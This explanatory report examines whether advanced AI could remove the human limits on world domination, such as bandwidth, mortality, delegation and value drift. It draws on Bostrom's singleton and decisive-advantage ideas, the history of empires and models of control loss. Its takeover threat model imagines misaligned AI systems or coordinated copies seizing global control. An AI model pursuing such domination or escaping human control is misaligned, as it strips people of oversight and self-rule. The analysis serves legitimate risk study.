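# Could advanced AI remove the human limits that have kept any one actor from dominating the world?

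## The question, its terms and the argument in four steps

No person, state or organisation has ever controlled the whole world, partly because of rival powers and partly because rulers have human limits. They can read only so many reports in a day, they grow old, and they can die of illness or violence. They also have to govern through ministers and soldiers who may disobey, and their own aims may change over time. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether machines would share these weaknesses, and whether an actor without them could rule the world, either for its own ends or on behalf of some person.

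The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the discussion the term "singleton", meaning a world order with a single highest authority. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and he listed AI among the technologies that might bring this about. His claim is a forecast, whereas this report asks the narrower question of whether AI would remove the human obstacles to world control for an actor that sought it, whether or not anyone will.

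### Domination and its neighbours

Domination, or global control, means that one actor can decide the outcome of any matter it cares about anywhere in the world, and that no coalition of others can stop it. An actor is anything that pursues one set of aims as a unit, whether a person, an organisation, an AI system or a coordinated set of agents. Both conditions must hold. A recluse who cares only about his own home and garden mostly gets his way, but any police force could stop him. A state with the world's strongest army may be able to defeat each of its opponents separately but lose to four of them together.

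Great influence falls short of domination. A company whose software runs on most of the world's phones affects people in every country, yet a large state can ban its products or break it up. A regional hegemon, a state that none of its neighbours can defy, still has to bargain with more distant powers. The ability to destroy also falls short. A group with a lethal enough virus might kill most of humanity without being able to govern the survivors. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant actor may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

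The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough that the actor who has it could achieve domination if it tried. How large that is depends on the opposition. A weapon that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. An actor can also have such a lead without using it, and the usual example is the period after 1945 when only the United States had usable atomic bombs. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of dead.

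It is doubtful that the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage. One commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Both claims are speculative. KatjaGrace's own remark is more useful here. She noted that even if the United States had won, a small group within it would have found it hard to dominate the world that way. A country counts as one actor only to the extent that its people act together.

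Pimpale would count an advantage as decisive only if the actor also has the plausible political will to use it, because a weapon nobody would ever fire gives no real power. This has some merit, but it combines the question of whether an actor has the advantage with the question of whether it would use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom holds that many of the restraints that keep human powers from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. Examining that claim requires treating the two questions separately.

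Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a government, in which everyone follows and enforces one moral code. A singleton therefore does not need a ruler who dominates everyone else. A world republic might itself count as a dominating actor if its institutions really did pursue one set of aims, but no person or party within it would dominate, because voters could remove them. However, an actor that achieved domination and used its power to keep it would create a singleton, even if it governed very lightly. Bostrom imagines, for example,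 a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and that the inhabitants hardly notice.

Domination could also be brief. Lock-in is a further state, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, has become very unlikely to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution with such AI and with uncontested economic and military dominance could pursue its aims for millions of years. They assume the institution is already dominant, in the main case because most of the world's powers agreed to make it so. Their argument is therefore mainly about how an actor might keep control of the world, not how it would gain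 it.

### Models, copies, agents and alignment

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers through training, in which a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and practice tasks and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and developers learn much of what a model will do only by testing it.

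Since a trained model is a file, its owner can run copies of it on thousands of machines at once. The copies have the same parameters, and so begin with the same skills and tendencies, but each has different work to do and a different record of what has happened so far. *AGIs as collectives* argues that whoever trains an AGI will have a commercial reason to copy it, since more copies can do more work, and will want to connect the copies so that they can share what they learn. The essay also allows that members of such a collective may have different goals, so a common origin does not by itself make the copies one actor.

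An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and set to work in a loop. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next, with no person approving each step. How much agents can do alone depends on the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded unaided at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites tests by the evaluation non-profit METR in which agents handled much longer tasks, of about a human work week. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue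 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, trusts OpenAI's figures more than METR's because test tasks are tidier than real work. By either measure, the agents of late 2026 are not yet AGI in the sense above, and the argument has much force only if "advanced AI" means AGI.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims that people intend it to have. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are optimistic that it will eventually be solved, but they concede that nobody has a solution yet and that people currently understand how to predict and control one another better than they do advanced AI. Obedient AI, called "intent-aligned" in the technical literature, tries to do what the person or group in charge of it wants. An AI system that faithfully serves a tyrant is fully obedient, so obedience does not imply goodness. A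 misaligned system has aims that nobody intended, and if it is capable enough, it may be an actor in its own right.

### Five limits and three kinds of actor

Bandwidth is the rate at which a mind or an organisation can take in, pass on and act on information. A single ruler has so little of it that most of what happens in a large state never reaches him. He is also physically fragile, because he has one body in one place, and an assassin or an infection can end his rule. Even if he escapes both, his lifespan is limited. He has to delegate, which creates the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when someone who acts for another has different aims or knows things the other does not. Finally, he is subject to value drift, a change in what an agent or institution aims at that its earlier self would have rejected. This can happen within one ruler's reign or over several reigns of a dynasty.

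Whether AI would remove these limits depends on who the ruler is to be.

- A person or small group might command obedient AI, for instance a president who stages a coup with AI systems where earlier plotters needed officers and troops.
- One AI system might act through many copies. Shulman's word for a group of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims is "superorganism".
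- A bloc of different AI systems, from different developers and with different aims, might act together. Its members could keep to a bargain, or they could merge, which means handing their resources to one new system built to serve an agreed compromise.

A dictator served by obedient AI can have machines read every report from every province and carry out orders that a general would have refused. But he still ages, and unless medicine changes that, he will one day have to leave the machines to an heir who may want something else. An AI system running in many copies has no aging body, and losing any one machine does it little harm.

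### The four premises

The argument that AI would make domination feasible has four steps.

1. Domination needs an actor that is unified, informed, durable and constant in its aims.
2. Human limits are a main reason why no actor has met that condition.
3. Advanced AI would escape those limits.
4. No other barrier would suffice without them.

If all four steps hold, some actor built on advanced AI could dominate the world. But the steps are quite different kinds of claims, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

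The first premise states what domination requires. An actor is not unified if it cannot keep its own servants working toward its purposes, and it is not informed if it has too little bandwidth. Each requirement is a matter of degree. A ruler could dominate the world for a decade without being immortal, so a critic can fairly ask how much durability or constancy domination requires.

Premise 2 is a modest claim about history. Because it is worded as "a main reason", it can be true even if rivals, distance and poverty were main reasons too.

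Premise 3 consists of fifteen predictions about technology, one for each combination of the five limits and the three kinds of actor. The campaign group PauseAI gives a compressed version of the premise in *AI takeover*, its case for halting AI development. It says that instances of one AI can work together at the speed of light, share a single goal, run on any computer, and go without food or sleep. PauseAI concludes from these and other advantages that humans would be very unlikely to stop a takeover attempt. This follows only if nothing else stands in the way, and humans defending themselves might well have AI systems on their own side. PauseAI also assumes that copies would share a single goal, which still needs to be shown.

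Most of the dispute is over premise 4. Pimpale collects several objections to the idea that a lead in AI would turn into a decisive advantage, none of which concerns a ruler's body, memory or lifespan. A new weapon may need large amounts of power and slow physical experiments, however clever its designer. Armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may fail in the field. The victim of a devastating attack may still launch a few nuclear weapons in return. Secrets leak, which shrinks the lead. If AI systems become strongly superhuman over months or years, which is the fastest Pimpale expects from current methods, several projects may improve together, with none far ahead. Technology can also create new barriers to domination, and Bostrom himself thought that wider use of cryptography might make centrally controlled singletons harder to form.

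Defenders of premise 4 can reply that most of these obstacles only delay a patient actor, and that an institution well ahead of its rivals could build enough loyal AI systems to overwhelm all opposition. *AGI and Lock-in* argues the second point in detail, but for an institution that is already dominant. The objections apply earlier, while an actor is still trying to turn a modest lead into dominance.

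History can help us assess premise 2 much more than it can help with premise 4. Every conqueror on record had all five human limits and also faced external obstacles such as rivals, oceans and empty treasuries. No past case shows how well those obstacles would restrain an actor without the human limits. The record may show which of these limits and obstacles stopped the people who came closest to dominating the world.

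## Why no ruler or state has dominated the world so far

Human limits are one of at least four possible reasons why nobody has dominated the world. Each predicts something different about the past, but several can be true at once.

- If the main limits lie inside the actor, large empires should break up from within, when a ruler dies or a governor stops obeying, even if no outsider is strong enough to beat them.
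- If rivals are the main obstacle, a rising power should face a growing alliance and lose to it.
- If distance is the main obstacle, the size of the largest states should follow the speed of messages and armies, and telegraphs and aircraft should have removed most of the difficulty.
- If those who could have tried did not want to, there should be at least one power that had the means and stopped short.

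### Rivals who combine against the strongest

Political scientists call it "balancing" when states join forces against whichever power looks strongest. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Kenneth Waltz as a leading proponent of this view, which holds that when one state gains too much power, the rest oppose it, so that success leads to failure. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), an essay on a history blog, explains that weaker powers keep some independence only as long as the stronger ones compete, so they do not want anyone to win. The essay finds this pattern in European politics from 1500 to 1945. Napoleon and Hitler both fit it well, since each overran most of the continent in a few years and then lost to a coalition whose members had little in common except their enemy.

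Balancing can also fail. ACOUP gives the ancient example of a coalition that lost to Macedon. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, even though they could see the threat for decades. It then ruled everything its subjects would have thought of as the civilised world.

Weak states also do not always want to resist. They may join the stronger side instead, which political scientists call bandwagoning, and Schweller argues that they often do so in the hope of sharing the winnings. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions in Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. States often combined against a would-be hegemon in Europe, but did so much less often at sea, where stronger leading naval states faced fewer and smaller opposing coalitions and had larger alliances on their side. Levy and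 Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. If this is right, states react to threats against their land rather than to power itself, and an actor that gained its power through trade or technology might meet little resistance until quite late.

The overall record still suggests that rivalry is an obstacle to domination. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that no state has managed for long to shape the international system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense. But this could be because rivals stopped the strongest state, or because the strongest state was never strong or united enough to dominate even without their resistance.

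### Distance and the reach of government

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace*, written in the 1790s, that a world government would fail even if nobody opposed it from outside. He wrote that laws lose force as a government's reach extends, so a universal monarchy would first become a soulless despotism and then decay into anarchy. He assumed that rulers would want one, but thought nature prevents them from getting it by dividing peoples through language and religion. He thought lasting peace would come from a balance among vigorous powers, not from a despotism that weakens them all. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a scholarly article on Kant, links the danger of despotism to a world state created by coercion, which is the kind a dominating actor would create.

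Kant's claim could be about distance, because orders from a remote capital arrive late, or about people, because officials stop obeying when nobody is watching them. Measurements of empires give some support to both readings. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of states on maps in historical atlases. He listed the three largest states at intervals from 3000 BC to 1975 and expected errors of about 10%.

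The size of the largest states grew unevenly. Until about 700 BC, no state was larger than 1.3 million square kilometres. In a roughly circular country of that size, the border is about 650 km from the capital. A rider without fresh horses covered at most 100 km a day, so Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, concluded that central control faded about a week's journey from the capital. By 500 BC, Persia had reached 5.5 million square kilometres. Relay stations for messengers explain part of the increase, but Taagepera thinks the Persians had also learned to give governors power without losing the ability to take it back. Earlier kings had not learned this, and their governors tended to become independent princes. He adds that China later split the authority in each province among three officials, who kept watch on one another.

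A third rise began around 1600, when European states conquered peoples with weaker technology faster than European technology could spread. The telegraph later cut the time for a message to cross the world from months to hours. In 1925 the British empire covered 26% of the world's dry land outside Antarctica (about 35 million of 133 million square kilometres), the largest share any state has ever held. *How Top States Have Become Larger*, a chapter by Taagepera and Nemčok in *More People, Fewer States* (2024), attributes all three phases to faster messages. The book names the phases after runners, riders and engineers.

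Kant was right that distance limited how far a state could rule, but new methods of government and communication moved that limit outward several times. Distance also explains little about the last hundred years. If slow messages had been the final obstacle, the largest states should have kept growing after 1925, but they shrank. Taagepera's explanation is that the European empires depended on the technological weakness of the people they ruled, and broke up as the technology spread.

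Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a historian's blog post, argues that nobody knows enough about the empire of the Medes in Iran to give its area. Taagepera put it at 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC, but according to the post, all that is certain is that the Medes held part of the central Zagros mountains and could bully some neighbours. Without the Medes, the jump still happens, but it starts with the Persians a few decades later. A more basic problem is that an empire's area doesn't measure its power. Taagepera himself calls the political importance of area "very indirect" and any attempt to measure the power of past empires "pure guessing".

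He also tried to extend the trend into the future. For this he used an "effective number" of states, which counts large states for more than small ones:

N = A² / Σ Aᵢ²

Here A is the world's total land area and Aᵢ is the area of each state. N would be 1 if one state held all the land, and 4 if four equal states shared it. Taagepera found that N had fallen from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995, with a low of 9 at the height of the British empire. The best fit was N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. It reaches 1 around 3800. The same calculation with population instead of land gives about 4300. Taagepera and Nemčok later put the combined date around 5000 and thought a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

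These dates give little reason for reassurance or worry, because they are based on the assumption that states will keep growing at their average rate over the past 5,000 years. The curve smooths over sudden breaks, such as a technology that quickly changed how one centre could govern. Growth might also stop, because past records often came from taking deserts, steppe and tundra that hardly anyone defended. Taagepera points out that states have now divided up all such land except Antarctica, so a new record would have to come at another state's expense.

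### How long empires last

Empires have grown much larger over five millennia but have not lasted longer. Taagepera calculated how long each large state stayed above half its peak size. The median was 130 years throughout, and states that expanded fast tended to shrink sooner.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) used Taagepera's earlier data on 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under this distribution, an empire's chance of falling in the next year does not depend on its age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) studied 168 empires and found a mean lifetime of 298 years and a median of 210. If these lifetimes are also exponential, the probability of lasting at least t years is about e^(−t/298), and an empire of any age has a 71% chance of surviving another century. Ciliberti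 notes that his statistical test did not rule out the exponential pattern, but that this does not prove it. His dataset also counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reach a different conclusion about the effect of age in *The vulnerability of aging states*. In their data on hundreds of premodern states, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Their result is more convincing than Arbesman's because they used more cases and two separate databases, which showed the same pattern, according to an article on the website Resilience. However, Ciliberti's larger sample still fits the older view, and the answer may depend on what each researcher counts as the end of a state.

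These results are weak evidence about why empires fell. A constant risk of collapse would fit unpredictable invasions, but it would also fit incompetent heirs who happened to inherit the throne. A rising risk suggests that something inside the state gets worse. Scheffer and colleagues mention environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at the expense of the rest. Most of these internal causes have little to do with a ruler's attention, body or memory. An empire run by machines could also exhaust its soil, for example. Internal and external causes also interact. Tim Kohler, one of the study's authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the condition of the society they strike.

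*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* uses a simulation to study why large states rise and fall. In the model, agrarian states grow, annex one another and sometimes collapse when population growth leaves too few positions for members of the elite. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed in this way and neighbours annexed the rest, but all the largest empires collapsed from within, because a very large state has few neighbours that can invade it. This fits the idea that rivals limit medium-sized powers while internal conflict ends the largest ones. But the mechanism of internal collapse is an assumption built into the model, so the result only shows what would follow if that mechanism were real.

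A ruler's death does not usually end an empire. A state that lasts two or three centuries outlives many rulers. Succession becomes dangerous under particular arrangements, such as those the Mongols had.

### The Mongol empire

The Mongols came closer than anyone before them to ruling all of Eurasia. Taagepera estimates that their empire covered 18 million square kilometres in 1250 and 24 million in 1300, whereas the largest state a century earlier covered 2.3 million. Yet he sees no great difference in kind between the Mongols' technology and political organisation and those of the Persians 17 centuries before.

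The Mongol conquests continued after Genghis Khan died in 1227, because he had already chosen his son Ögedei to succeed him. Later successions were more disruptive. Ögedei died in December 1241 while Mongol armies were in Hungary, and they withdrew a few months later. Historians disagree about whether the commanders left to help choose a new khan or because they were short of pasture and had too many fortresses still to take. The throne stood empty for over four years after Ögedei's death. The next khan died in 1248 after a short reign, and his successor, Möngke, purged rival branches of the family to secure his position.

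Möngke's death on campaign in China in 1259 led to the lasting division of the Mongol Empire. Two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each claimed the throne and fought a civil war until 1264. A third brother, Hülegü, pulled most of his army out of Syria, and in 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the force he had left behind. By 1262 Hülegü was at war with his cousin Berke, who ruled the Mongols of the western steppe. From then on the empire was in effect four states, which sometimes recognised a common overlord but no longer pursued the same aims.

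Limited lifespans and the need to delegate therefore combined to break up the Mongol Empire. Genghis had given his sons and their heirs their own peoples, pastures and troops. Nobody could have governed so large an area without such princes, but each time a great khan died, several men with armies had reason to want the throne or to ignore whoever got it. Value drift probably contributed too, since Berke had become a Muslim and Hülegü had sacked Baghdad and killed the caliph.

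The Mongol case also shows a weakness in the data on area, which can make several rival states look like one actor. Taagepera's figure for Mongol territory is highest in 1300, when the Mongols had already been fighting one another for forty years. In doubtful cases, he favored the larger or more durable entity, which is reasonable for a study of territory.

Human limits kept the Mongols from holding their empire together, but even without those limits, geography would have stopped them well short of global control. With an undying khan and perfectly loyal princes, the empire would probably have expanded further in Eurasia, but it could not have ruled the Americas, which the Mongols did not know existed. Kublai Khan's two invasions of Japan failed because of storms and Japanese resistance. The empire had divided by then, but he could still draw on the resources of Korea and, by the second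 invasion, all of China.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only state with atomic weapons. It also had the strongest navy and air force, and its factories made about half of the world's manufactured goods. It used this position to gain a great deal of influence, but it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union or rule the world. Instead, it demobilised most of its army. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place.

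Historians give two kinds of reason for this restraint. One is that the American advantage was smaller than it looks. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs and few aircraft fitted to carry them, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep Soviet troops out of western Europe.

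Another reason is that few Americans wanted such a war. The public was tired of fighting and wanted its soldiers home. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack immoral, and allies whose help was essential would have been appalled. Some of those in charge also believed the monopoly would last much longer than the four years it did, so they saw no hurry.

It is hard to separate the effect of the arsenal's size from that of the moral objections. Had the arsenal been ten times larger, the hawks might have won more of the arguments, or the moral objections might have stood. The case is weak evidence that a state with a decisive advantage will decline to use it, because the United States probably did not have one. It is better evidence that a democracy with a large lead does not automatically start working toward domination. Britain, France and nine other countries signed an alliance with the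 United States, the strongest power in the world, in April 1949 because they thought Soviet troops were a greater danger than American bombs, much as one would expect from Levy and Thompson's work.

### Why a human organisation might hold back

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several things that could stop a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage from using it to form a singleton, and argues that an AI system might be free of them.

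People's ambitions are usually limited because each further gain matters less to them than the one before. Someone with a comfortable fortune will not bet it all on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not risk its whole territory for a small chance of a vast one. An AI system might value every additional unit of resources as much as the last. People also often settle for what is good enough, or refuse to break certain moral rules whatever the expected gain. They are also uncertain whether a bid for power would work and what would follow, while a superintelligent system might be able to predict the result with more confidence.

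Internal coordination is another obstacle to seizing power. Suppose a hundred people share power and sixty of them could take it from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might do it again. All sixty therefore have some reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI agent has no such factions to fear. Conquest is also destructive and expensive. Even in 1948, a nuclear war for world control would have killed huge numbers of people and cost a vast amount of money, whereas an actor with a large enough technological lead might disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

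Bostrom argues that an AI system might lack the restraints that hold people back, but the strength of this argument depends on the restraint and the actor. If domination required less sacrifice, it would tempt any actor with a sufficient lead, including a human one. Limited aims and caution depend on the system's goals, and a system trained to have modest aims or firm prohibitions would hold back much as a person would. A president who commands obedient AI would still have his own aims and caution, but he would no longer need accomplices or fear that they would turn on him. A bloc of different AI systems would still face the risk that some members would combine against the others.

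### How much weight the premise can bear

There is good evidence that human limits were a main constraint on the great land empires. Better methods of delegation made these empires larger, and quarrels over succession broke the greatest of them when no outside power could have done so. The evidence that human limits are a main reason nobody has dominated the whole world is much weaker. Before steamships and telegraphs, nobody could have governed every continent, no matter how loyal their officials were or how long they lived. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) similarly argues that world government has not been technologically feasible for long enough for its absence to tell us much. That leaves about 150 years of evidence and a few serious contenders. Coalitions beat Germany twice, Britain's lead faded as others industrialised, and the United States held back from seeking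 domination when its advantage was probably too small anyway.

In these modern cases, rivals and reluctance are more visible than any ruler's lack of time or loyal servants. Better information or a more obedient staff might have prevented some of Hitler's blunders, but nobody can say whether he would then have withstood the combined industry of the United States, the Soviet Union and the British empire. The premise supports the claim that an actor without human limits would be free of a real and sometimes decisive obstacle, but not the stronger claim that such an actor would have won.

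## Bandwidth, or how much one centre can know and direct

Relay riders and telegraphs helped empires grow by bringing news to the capital sooner, but someone there still had to read it, decide what to do and write an order that a distant official would understand. A ruler can take in only so much. When he has others read and decide for him, he misses some of what they know, and the people who do the work don't learn everything he wants. This would happen even if every official shared his goals exactly.

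### What one mind can take in

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews almost a century of measurements and concludes that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their figure for typing shows the method. An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters a word. The keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

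(120 / 60) words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers do not explain this low rate, because people also take in information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second. The other results range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

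The estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a key slightly harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's rate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, and governing is a conscious task. The estimate also does not measure the quality or importance of a decision, so a ruler's choice of whether to go to war counts as a single bit.

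For a ruler, the low rate matters mainly because it limits what he can know. If he reads reports for 16 hours a day at 10 bits per second, he gets through about 115,000 words. If a million officials each send him a 300-word page every day, he reads one page in 2,600. Even at the top reading speed in Zheng and Meister's table, he reads about one in 580.

He cannot make up the difference by reading several reports at once. Zheng and Meister point out that the eyes and ears process a huge number of signals in parallel, but people consciously think about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this limit, since the brain seems to have more than enough neurons to follow several lines of thought at once.

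Machines do not share this limit. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of tournaments in the video game StarCraft let AI players compete with humans only after slowing them to a human rate of action. But for controlling a large territory, the number of machines matters more than the speed of each one. A million copies of a model could read all million pages in a few seconds. Somebody or something would then have to combine the million readings into one policy, a task human rulers have always delegated to a hierarchy.

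### What a chain of command loses

The economist Oliver Williamson built the standard model of this problem in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett on what happens when people pass a message or picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

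Williamson thought that passing through layers of management degrades reports and orders in the same way. He added that a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. He called the combined effect "control loss". Differing aims make it worse, but he says it exists even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*).

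In the model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. It lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is the same at every level, an organisation with *n* levels keeps a fraction

A = aⁿ⁻¹

of what the person at the top intended. The exponent is *n* − 1 because seven levels have six links between them. If each manager has ten subordinates, an organisation with seven levels has 10⁶, or a million, people at the bottom. With *a* = 0.9 it keeps 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the leader's intentions. With *a* = 0.99 it keeps 94%.

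Williamson also worked out how large a firm should be. Let *s* be the number of subordinates per manager, P the price of a unit of output, r the cost per unit apart from wages, w₀ a worker's wage, and b the factor by which pay rises at each level. Net revenue is then approximately

(P − r)(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ / (s − b)

Each new level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but multiplies useful output only by *as*. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives the most profitable number of levels:

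aⁿ⁻¹ = [w₀ / (P − r)] × [s / (s − b)] × [ln s / ln(as)]

Suppose a perfectly directed worker produces twice his wage, pay rises by half at each level, and each manager has ten subordinates. With *a* = 0.9, the best firm has between five and six levels and about 39,000 workers at the bottom. With *a* = 0.95, it has nearly eleven levels and about 8 billion workers, roughly the population of the world. With *a* = 0.99, it has more than fifty levels, so in practice control loss no longer limits its size. The wages and prices in this example are invented, but in this model the best firm's size is generally extremely sensitive to *a*. AI might therefore remove this limit on size by cutting the loss at each level from a tenth to a twentieth, without making delegation perfect.

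This conclusion depends on the model, and critics have attacked its assumption that errors accumulate uncorrected. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* shows that ties between people at the same level can reduce the loss, since colleagues can check with each other what the boss meant. The loss also depends on what the boss is trying to control. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and found that output control, in which managers judge subordinates by results, passed through three levels with little loss. Behaviour control, in which managers supervise how people work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, because local conditions determined it. A ruler who sets targets therefore has a higher *a* than one who tries to dictate methods.

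Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are much gloomier, concluding that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but their simulation gives little support for so strong a claim. They simulated a boss and a completely honest, obedient worker over 100 rounds of decisions. The boss's orders were only as good as her information, which depended on whether she knew what to ask for. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs, and the other two also collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control never collapsed. The collapse appeared after they raised that relationship to the power of 1.2. They had some experimental grounds for the change, but they admit that the model proves nothing.

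Computers might raise *a*, the share of an intention that a subordinate carries out, because they can copy orders exactly. A file can pass through a thousand machines and arrive unchanged, so AI managers would not turn a drawing of an owl into a cat by recopying it. But exact copying only delivers the words, and a subordinate can receive an order letter for letter and still misjudge what it requires in his own district.

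### Coase on firms and Hayek on local knowledge

Thirty years before Williamson, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist and why one big firm does not produce everything. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) sets out Coase's answer. Buying in the market has costs, such as finding the right price and negotiating a contract. Organising the same work inside a firm has other costs, such as deciding what to produce, misallocating resources and weakening employees' motivation. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs more than leaving it to the market.

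Some evidence suggests that large organisations face such a limit. Canbäck cites a 1978 study by Adelman, which found that concentration among the 117 largest American industrial firms was 45% in both 1931 and 1960. Canbäck's own calculation gave the same figure for 1994. If size had no drawbacks, the largest firms should have taken over more of the economy. His *Bureaucratic limits of firm size* (2003) used data on 784 large American manufacturers and found that the drawbacks of size reduced growth and profitability, although economies of scale had the opposite effect. A summary of the same research adds that no American business then had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart has since grown to about two million employees, so a million was not a fixed ceiling. These findings also cannot show how much of the problem comes from lost information, because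 large firms have other problems, such as weak incentives and self-interested managers.

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central control is more fundamental than Williamson's. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, his 1945 essay against central economic planning, he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge changes constantly, and most of it is missing from the statistics planners receive. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users worldwide economise, although hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce.

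Williamson's control loss happens to information sent through a hierarchy, but Hayek was worried about knowledge that people never send. Even a hierarchy with no control loss (*a* = 1) would miss this knowledge, often because the person who has it does not know that it matters until he uses it.

### The case that AI escapes the limit

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case that AI would remove these limits in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company in which AGIs do all the work, including management. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, so it is useful for the mechanisms it describes rather than as a forecast.

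Patel starts with the ability to copy an AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee about 200,000 employees, but a company could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. The copies would review every piece of code, set the strategy for every product and answer every customer. In Williamson's terms, this should raise *a*, because a subordinate who thinks exactly like his superior is likely to understand an order as it was meant. It should also reduce the need for layers of management, since the number of copies depends only on how many chips the firm can afford.

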